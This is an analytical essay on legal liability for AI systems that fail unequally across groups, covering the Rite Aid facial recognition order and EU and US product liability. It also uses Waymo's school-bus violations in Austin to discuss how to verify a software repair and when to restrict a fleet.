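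A hospital could reply in court that withholding a harmful tool from a patient is not worse treatment. That defence works if the patient's doctors find more cases without the tool than the tool would, but fails if they find fewer.

The hospital's legal position also depends on which characteristic it uses to restrict a tool. Both countries allow some age limits that have a good reason, so restricting a tool to adults is fairly safe legally. For restrictions by sex, HHS's rules let a provider withhold a service that it reasonably judges is "not clinically appropriate for a particular individual", if the decision is not biased or a pretext for discrimination. That should help a hospital that offers the Cambridge breast cancer tool only to women, though the words "particular individual" are a reason to let doctors make exceptions.

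Treating people differently by race is the hardest to defend in law. In British law, direct race discrimination generally cannot be justified. American courts apply strict scrutiny to racial classifications by public bodies and, under Title VI, by federally funded organisations. Even a well-meant classification must be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. A hospital that withheld a skin-lesion tool from Black patients would struggle to meet this standard, because race is a poor proxy for skin tone. Measuring skin tone around the lesion would be more accurate and easier to defend.

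Reserving a second reader for Black patients would also classify them by race. LeadingAge reports that HHS's July rule removed a provision that had let funded organisations give special consideration to race to reach underserved groups. An American hospital that wants to copy NICE's extra check should base it on measured skin tone or give it to everyone. No court appears to have decided whether selective deployment of a medical AI tool is discrimination.

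### Defective products in the United States

People injured by a product can sue its maker. The rules vary by state, but many states follow the test in the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of the law. Under that test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and not using it made the product not reasonably safe.

In the earlier example of a driverless fleet, slowing down during school hours prevented some injuries to children. A child hit by a car going at normal speed could argue that the slower version was a reasonable alternative. The company could reply that its fleet injured fewer people in total than human drivers would have, but slowing down would have kept that benefit. The child would also have to show that the lower speed would have prevented the injury or made it less serious, and a gap in average miss rates doesn't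 prove what caused a particular crash.

California makes some of these claims easier. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The 1969 case about the swerving car established that bystanders can sue there too.

A maker can also be liable for failing to warn if a reasonable warning would have prevented the injury. Makers of medical devices can usually meet the duty to warn by warning the doctor, so Rayline's detailed notice would help its maker much more than a statement that performance may vary. A warning generally does not excuse a design that the maker could reasonably have made safer.

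FDA approval sometimes blocks state-law claims over medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most such claims over devices that had passed the agency's strictest review. Most AI devices reach the market through a less strict process that usually does not block these claims.

The law is less settled on whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a case against Character.AI proceed, treating its chatbot app as a product for claims about the app's design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

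An injured person can often win compensation for a defective design without proving that the maker knew of the danger. Knowledge matters most for punitive damages, which courts add to punish a conscious disregard for safety. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions, and some fixes cost less than $10 a car. A jury awarded a badly burned 13-year-old about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld that amount.

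If a Cruise car had hit a child, the family's lawyers would have wanted the memo saying that the company was missing its safety target for children. Punitive awards can still be very large. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, $200 million of it punitive, over a crash in which a Tesla using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system killed one bystander and injured another. Tesla said it would appeal.

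### The new European directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. It counts software as a product, including AI that runs in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was at fault.

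A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, its foreseeable uses and the specific needs of the group it is meant for. Software sold for all adults could therefore be defective if it misses too much disease in young women, even when its overall miss rate is low.

The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach under the old rules in *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. It held that if a group of such devices has a potential defect, a court may treat every device in the group as defective without proof that a particular device has the fault. The judges relied partly on how vulnerable these patients are.

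A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. The biggest change for AI is that, under the new directive, the maker loses this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If an update makes a robotaxi worse at detecting children, its maker can't defend itself by showing that the car detected them well when sold. An update that substantially changes an older product can also bring that product under the new rules.

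Claimants will find it easier to get evidence, because once they show that a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant documents and will presume a defect if the maker refuses. The maker can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant, so it can't plead ignorance if it skipped a test that any competent developer could have run.

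### The Rite Aid order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against an unfair practice without proving discrimination. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

In 2023 the FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of facial recognition met this test. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used the technology in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed customers, searched them or called the police. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly white ones. According to the complaint, Rite Aid had neither tested the software's accuracy nor asked its two suppliers whether anyone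 else had. It also did not tell customers about the system, so they could hardly avoid it. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. The company had to delete the photographs and any models built from them. Before using any other biometric surveillance, or facial recognition after the ban, it would have to assess the risks in writing and repeat the assessment every year. Each assessment would have to cover whether the system would disproportionately harm people because of their race, sex, age or disability, "alone or in combination". That wording would cover failures like the false matches of Black women in the British police tests. Baker Botts' *FTC Order Settling AI Bias Claim Outlines Some Baseline Best Practices* adds that the company would have to test each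 system every year in realistic conditions, and shut it down if it could not deal with the risks.

IAPP's *Biased AI systems face the music* reports that Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, called the order a "strong baseline" for an algorithmic fairness programme. Rite Aid may never run such a programme, because it closed its last stores in October 2025.

The FTC's next case on the subject concerned IntelliVision's advertising claim that its facial recognition software had no gender or racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked the data to support this claim (Faegre Drinker, *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, 2025). A final order in January 2025 prohibits IntelliVision from misrepresenting how its software performs across genders, ethnicities and skin tones (Digital Policy Alert, *FTC issued final order in investigation into IntelliVision*).

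Later that month President Trump signed an order telling agencies to revisit actions taken under the previous administration's AI policy. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes the order as a significant shift. In December 2025 the FTC withdrew its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews. The FTC does not appear to have brought another case over unequal error rates, but the law on unfair practices has not changed, so a later commission could bring one.

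### Does liability discourage testing?

A company may prefer not to test for a failure if a document showing that it knew of the failure can add millions to the damages. In an invented example, a product has a 20% chance of failing for some group. A test costs $0.5 million and a repair costs $12 million. If the failure exists and isn't repaired, the company will pay $10 million in compensation, plus $30 million in punitive damages if its records show that it knew.

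| What the company does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Does not test | $2.0 million |
| Tests, and repairs any failure | $2.9 million |
| Tests, and changes nothing | $8.5 million |

Not testing is the cheapest choice only because the repair is expensive. If the repair cost less than $7.5 million, a company would pay less by testing and repairing than by not testing. Punitive damages also make it much more expensive to find a failure and ignore it, as they are meant to. They discourage testing mainly when a company expects that it couldn't afford to fix what it found.

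Companies have less legal reason to avoid subgroup tests in Europe, where punitive damages are rare and a company can owe compensation whether or not it knew about the failure. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI companies avoid these tests for legal reasons, and a company that avoided them would have little reason to record why.

One response is to punish companies for not knowing about failures that testing could have revealed. If the company that did not test had a 50% chance of paying the punitive damages anyway, its expected cost would rise from $2 million to $5 million, and testing would be cheaper. But after an accident, almost any group can seem like one the company should obviously have tested for. Regulators could reduce the risk of judging in hindsight by naming in advance the groups that a developer must test for, such as children for a driverless car.

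Another option is to require testing, as *Bridges* does for British public bodies and the Rite Aid order did for one company. A duty to test needs a minimum sample size, or a company could comply with a test too small to reveal a gap. American agencies have ended disparate-impact enforcement, which removes one reason for hospitals to look for racial gaps but also makes it less risky to find one. It is unclear which effect is larger.

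The law could also protect companies that test and disclose. Suppose the company warns hospitals and pays $1 million for extra readers, which halves the compensation it owes, and the law exempts it from punitive damages. Its expected cost falls to $1.7 million, less than if it had never tested. American credit law already lets a lender keep the results of some voluntary discrimination tests out of court, but only if it takes corrective action when it finds a likely violation.

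Critics of protecting companies from punitive damages worry that companies will use the protection to hide what they know. Injured people should therefore keep their right to compensation, and the protection should end if a company misses its deadline for a repair. With those limits, the best arrangement is probably to require companies to test their systems on named groups, and to protect the companies that report and act on what they find. The testing requirement is needed because protection alone would not influence a company that prefers not to know about failures.

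| Route | What triggers it | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Title VI, US | Intentional discrimination by race, colour or national origin in a federally funded programme | The person affected, federal agencies |
| 45 CFR 92.210, US | Discrimination through a clinical tool, or no reasonable effort to identify and reduce the risk | HHS |
| Equality duty, Britain | A public body's failure to give proper thought to discrimination | People with a sufficient interest, the equality regulator |
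| Indirect discrimination, Britain | A neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without justification | The person affected |
| Product liability, US | An injury from a defective design or a missing warning | The injured person, often including bystanders |
| Product Liability Directive, EU | An injury from a defective product, including software | The injured person, or the family after a death |
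| FTC Act, US | An unfair practice or a misleading claim | The FTC |

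## Checking a repair and deciding when a restriction ends

A developer that finds a failure usually promises to repair it. Someone then has to decide whether the repair works and whether to restrict the system until that is clear. Waymo and the school district in Austin, Texas, have disagreed about both since late 2025, when the district found that Waymo's robotaxis were driving past stopped school buses. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, unless it is on the far side of a divided highway.

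### How a software update caused the failure

Waymo's cars have long had a feature that stops them blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo later explained in its recall report to NHTSA that, after this change, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on.

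The first case Waymo knows of happened on September 22. A video from Atlanta that day showed a car coming out of a side street and driving around a stopped school bus, which led NHTSA to open its investigation on October 17. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), investigators thought earlier incidents were likely, because the cars were driving about two million miles a week.

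Austin's school district had cameras on its buses but checked the footage for Waymo's cars only after the Atlanta incident. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By November 20 the district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week.

Waymo's engineers had found the cause in October. On November 5 the company assured Austin ISD that software updates were in place, and it began installing a fix that reached the last car on November 17. The district replied on November 20 in a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), pointing out that five of the 19 violations came after that assurance. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

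Some of those five cars may not have had the new software yet, so the violations are weak evidence that the fix didn't work. They do suggest that Waymo reassured the district too early. The district demanded that Waymo stop service from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later Topka (2025), NHTSA's head of defect investigations, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped service or planned to, but did not order it to stop.

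On December 1, another Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. By then every car had the fix. Community Impact reported that the district asked again for a pause and that Waymo refused because it disagreed with the district's risk assessment. The company said its cars were now better than human drivers in this situation and had one-twelfth as many injury crashes with pedestrians.

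Waymo filed its recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. A software recall is a formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy, and no car has to go to a garage. Waymo owned all the cars and had finished installing the remedy three weeks earlier, so the recall did not change how they drove. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman counts the recall as a separate failed repair attempt, but the recall report describes only the November software.

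### Violations after the fix

In December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two of its cars. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that, according to a district official, two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations.

The best-documented violation happened on January 12, 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can only make recommendations, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading students. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five cars with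 human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved.

The November fix may have worked as designed here, since the car stopped and waited until a person gave it the wrong answer. The fix changed how the car's software accounts for blocking a bus, so it could not have prevented the person's mistake. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

There may be another cause. Koopman notes that in many of the videos the car never visibly stopped or even slowed, which the recall report's explanation doesn't cover. Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the defect, fewer than the 19 violations the district had counted by November 20, though some of those may not have led to a citation. Anyone checking this repair should therefore count every illegal pass, whatever caused it. NHTSA took this approach in its December questions to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*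 (2025), and also asked about the role of remote assistants, nearly six weeks before the Michigan mistake.

Austin's figures could not show whether the fix had helped. The district recorded five more violations between its letter and mid-January, or about one a week if holidays left five weeks of school. That is below the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, but even if nothing had changed, there was about a one in four chance of five or fewer violations.

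### The recall query

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether the remedy in an earlier recall was good enough. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that NHTSA will look for the causes of the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after November 17, 2025.

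NHTSA's filing, RQ26006, lists eight citations from Austin, but the total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The query could lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

The fix could also have prevented many incidents even though most of those recorded came after it. Suppose the cars drove 2 million miles a week for nine weeks with the fault, then 3 million a week for 30 school weeks with the fix. They would have driven five times as far with the fix as without it. Even if the fix prevented 75% of incidents per mile, 56% of all incidents would still have come after it. If it had prevented nearly all of them, most incidents would have come before it, so the finding suggests that something was still wrong.

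Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no school-bus citations since March. It also wants to discuss how recalls should work for software that keeps changing (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). Both sides could be right if the November fix was inadequate and later changes worked.

### Are the cars better than human drivers?

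Waymo does not appear to have published figures to support its claim that its cars outperform people around school buses. In Koopman's rough comparison for Austin, Waymo had 24 violations with about 200 cars, or about 12 per 100 cars, while human drivers had around 1 per 100.

That exaggerates the gap, because robotaxis are on the road all day. NHTSA's figures imply that each Waymo car drives about 1,000 miles a week, perhaps four times as far as a private car. Adjusting for mileage would reduce the gap from twelvefold to threefold. Koopman's count also includes the weeks before the fix, while Waymo's claim is about its cars after it. A proper comparison would divide illegal passes by encounters with stopped buses, for both robotaxis and human drivers. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car has encountered, but the answer does not appear to be public.

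The district's police also argue that people learn from a ticket and Waymo's cars do not. About 98% of drivers ticketed in the first half of the school year did not get a second ticket, but this is weak evidence of learning, because about 99% would avoid a second one if tickets were given at random to Austin's several hundred thousand cars. Illegal passes fell from at least 10,000 a year to a little over 7,000 after the district put cameras on all 519 of its buses, which is better evidence that enforcement works on people.

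### How many clean encounters a repair needs

If a repaired car fails with probability p in each encounter, the chance of n encounters in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n. A team therefore needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A single failure raises the total needed to about 4,700.

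| Failures during the test | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance that a car with a true rate of 1 in 3,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 37% |
| No more than 1 | 4,700 | 53% |
| No more than 2 | 6,300 | 65% |
| No more than 3 | 7,750 | 74% |

The last column shows that a short test can reject a good repair. A car that is three times as good as the target will still probably fail at least once in its first 3,000 encounters. A longer test that tolerates a few failures can pass more good repairs without passing more bad ones.

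The team has to choose the test's length in advance. If it plans to stop at 3,000 but extends the test to 4,700 whenever it sees one failure, a car with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 gets two chances to pass. Its chance of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%, and further extensions would raise it more.

Choosing the target matters just as much. Suppose each of the 200 cars in Austin met two stopped school buses per school day, or 2,000 a week for the fleet. At 1.5 violations a week, the cars were failing about once in 1,300 encounters before the repair, so they already met a target of 1 in 1,000. Even without the repair, they would have had about a one in ten chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a violation. A target of 1 in 10,000 would be more useful, but checking it would take 30,000 encounters without a violation, or 15 school weeks.

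Even 30,000 encounters without a failure would reveal little about rare situations. Two days after the Michigan assistant's mistake, a Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route. If one stopped bus in 100 is on such a route, only 300 of the 30,000 encounters would involve these buses. The upper limit on the failure rate would be 1 in 10,000 for all buses but 1 in 100 for special-needs buses. These encounters may also be riskier, because a wheelchair lift lengthens the stop and a waiting car has more time in which it might start moving. To collect more of them, Waymo could pool data from several cities or send cars with safety drivers to these routes.

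The same rule applies to Waymo's statement about citations. Schools were open for at least 20 weeks between March and early November 2026, so with no violations the upper limit is 3/20, or 0.15 a week, a tenth of Austin's rate the previous autumn. If the statement is accurate and Austin's cameras and police were working as before, the cars in Austin have improved a great deal. The statement is much weaker evidence for places where buses have no cameras. Los Angeles' school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents, but this is reassuring only if someone was recording incidents there.

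### What staged tests and simulation can add

The afternoon test in the Austin parking lot could not have measured the rate of a rare failure. If each of the two cars met a bus every two minutes for four hours, they would have had 240 encounters, and no failures in 240 encounters would only show that the failure rate was below 1 in 80. At the rate assumed above, the unrepaired cars would have gone the whole afternoon without a failure more than four times out of five.

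A staged test is much more useful for checking a known cause. Engineers can recreate the situation that made the old software drive on and run both versions in it. If the old version fails in half of its runs and the new one doesn't fail in 20, the repair has almost certainly changed the behaviour, because a car that still failed half the time would have about a one in a million chance of completing 20 runs without failing. If the old version never fails either, the engineers have not recreated the problem, and the new version's success is not evidence that the repair worked.

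The scenes should include a bus approached from a side street, a stop lasting several minutes and a dummy crossing late. Remote assistants should not know that it is a test, so that they handle requests from the cars as they normally would.

Simulation lets engineers replay recorded violations with the new software and vary the light, the traffic and the position of the children, without endangering anyone. This is an easy way to catch an update that brings back an old fault. But a thousand variations on each of 24 violations still come from only 24 real events. If flashing lights are easier to detect in the simulator than in low winter sun, the software can pass every simulated run and still fail on the street. Waymo reported "successful validation" of its fix before installing it, but a violation still occurred on December 1. Waymo's recall report did not describe the tests.

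### A monitoring plan

The Austin dispute lasted for months partly because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as too many violations or who could act on them. The district could demand a pause and threaten to go to court. A plan for the city could have looked like this (the numbers are invented).

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who counts? | The district, from its bus cameras, and the company, from its own recordings. They publish the violations and the number of encounters every month |
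| What triggers a restriction? | One illegal pass with a child in the road, or three illegal passes of any kind within four weeks |
| Who orders it? | The state regulator, within two days. The company can appeal but has to comply meanwhile |
| What does it restrict? | Driving past scheduled bus stops at the listed times, then all service in school hours if violations continue |
| What lifts it? | Clean runs in the staged scenes, then 3,000 clean encounters with safety drivers |
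| When does it end? | When the company meets those conditions. The regulator reviews it at the end of each school term |

A trigger for restricting the fleet should detect a real problem without being set off by isolated violations. With 2,000 encounters a week and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a properly repaired fleet would average 0.8 violations every four weeks. A trigger of three violations in four weeks would restrict that fleet 5% of the time, and would catch the old rate of 1.5 violations a week 94% of the time. A trigger of two would catch the old rate slightly more often, but would restrict the repaired fleet in about one four-week period in five.

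The company and the district both need to count violations, because each can miss some. A bus camera doesn't record what a remote assistant told the car, and the company may not recognise a violation that its software overlooked. NHTSA's questions to Waymo are a good model for the company's records. The agency asked how many stopped buses each car had encountered and, for each incident, which software the car was running, when it requested remote help and how Waymo found out.

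Cars that stay away from school buses can't show that they stop for them, so they can be tested with safety drivers before the restriction is lifted. Twenty supervised cars that each met ten buses a day would reach 3,000 encounters in 15 school days. Each time a safety driver had to brake for a bus would count as a failure. Because 3,000 encounters can't confirm a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the trigger should stay in force after the restriction ends.

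A restriction should not lapse just because a date has passed, since waiting doesn't repair software. But the regulator should have to justify keeping it at each review, or it could outlast the problem. Austin required a guarantee before service could resume, and Koopman wants Waymo to be "absolutely sure". No number of encounters can provide that certainty, so a company facing such a condition would never know when it had done enough.

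Evidence for a repair can also go out of date, because it applies only to the software version that produced it. Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025) reports that NHTSA ended a 14-month investigation of Waymo in July 2025, after two recalls. The update that caused the school bus failure came out in August. After any update that changes how the cars predict or yield to other vehicles, the company should repeat the staged and simulated tests, and the district should check its footage weekly for a while.

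### How medical devices handle changes

Under American medical device law, the maker of an AI device can ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make, the tests each change has to pass, and the risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release any change that fits it without a new application. A similar plan could suit robotaxis. Waymo could still release an urgent fix at once, as it did in November 2025, but the fix would have to pass tests that a regulator had already seen.

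The FDA can also require studies after a device goes on sale, and EU law requires manufacturers to collect safety data for as long as a device is in use. Such studies are more necessary in clinics than on roads, because a missed diagnosis isn't captured on video as a driving failure can be. To find missed diagnoses, a hospital that uses Rayline, the invented X-ray software, would have to ask radiologists to reread a sample of the X-rays that the software had marked as normal.

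A single hospital may also see too few cases to confirm that a repair worked. Rayline missed 22% of pneumonia cases in women aged 18 to 40. Suppose its maker wants to show that a repair has brought this below 10%, which takes about 30 cases without a miss. A hospital that X-rays 600 women in this age group a year, 5% of whom have pneumonia, will see 30 cases in that year. Even if the repaired software misses only 5% of cases, it has just a 21% chance of getting all 30 right. At the same miss rate, ten hospitals together would see 300 cases and about 15 misses, which would put the upper confidence limit on the miss rate at about 8%. The maker should therefore arrange to pool the hospitals' results before it releases the repair, and hospitals should keep the second reader until the results are available.

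### Repairing while the system runs, or restricting it first

There was a reasonable argument for Waymo's decision to keep running. Its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, and if it had stopped for more than eight hours each school day, people would have driven many of those trips instead. Whether that would have made children safer depends on how those people drive, as in the earlier school-hours calculation. On January 12, five human drivers drove past the same bus. None of Waymo's violations led to a collision, and keeping the fleet in service gives engineers more encounters with buses to learn from.

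As with Cruise, the absence of collisions is weak evidence of safety. The 24 illegal passes exposed children getting off the bus to a risk they had no say in. None ended in a collision, but the chance of hitting a child on any one pass could still be as high as about 12%. It is probably far lower, since the cars' pedestrian sensors were still working, but the violations themselves do not show that.

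Koopman's standard is that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation. Applying it to every situation anyone could describe would keep all robotaxis off the road. It is much more reasonable for a clear legal duty that comes up every school day, such as stopping for a school bus.

Waymo also had options between running as usual and stopping for eight hours, and Koopman lists several. School districts publish their bus stops with estimated times, and Austin has had a bus-tracking app since 2016, so Waymo could have kept its cars off those streets at those times. That wouldn't have depended on the cars recognising a bus. Waymo could also have had its cars treat every stopped school bus as if its lights were flashing, which would have made the question to the remote assistant unnecessary. Each measure would have caused some delay and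 a few detours.

A company with a new failure, no injuries and a plausible fix a few weeks away can reasonably keep most of its service running if it adopts cheap precautions of this kind. Waymo had a case for doing so in October 2025. After December 1, it had completed a fix and its cars had committed a further violation, so its confidence was no longer good evidence that the fix worked. A regulator should then have required at least the narrow restriction until Waymo had shown that the cars would stop. A restriction also gives a company an incentive to prove that a repair works rather than just declare it finished.

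If the district's cameras confirm that Waymo's cars had no violations in Austin from March to November 2026, a school-hours ban there would now be hard to justify. NHTSA could still reasonably ask Waymo to show the same result in cities where the buses have no cameras, starting by reporting how many stopped school buses its cars have encountered.
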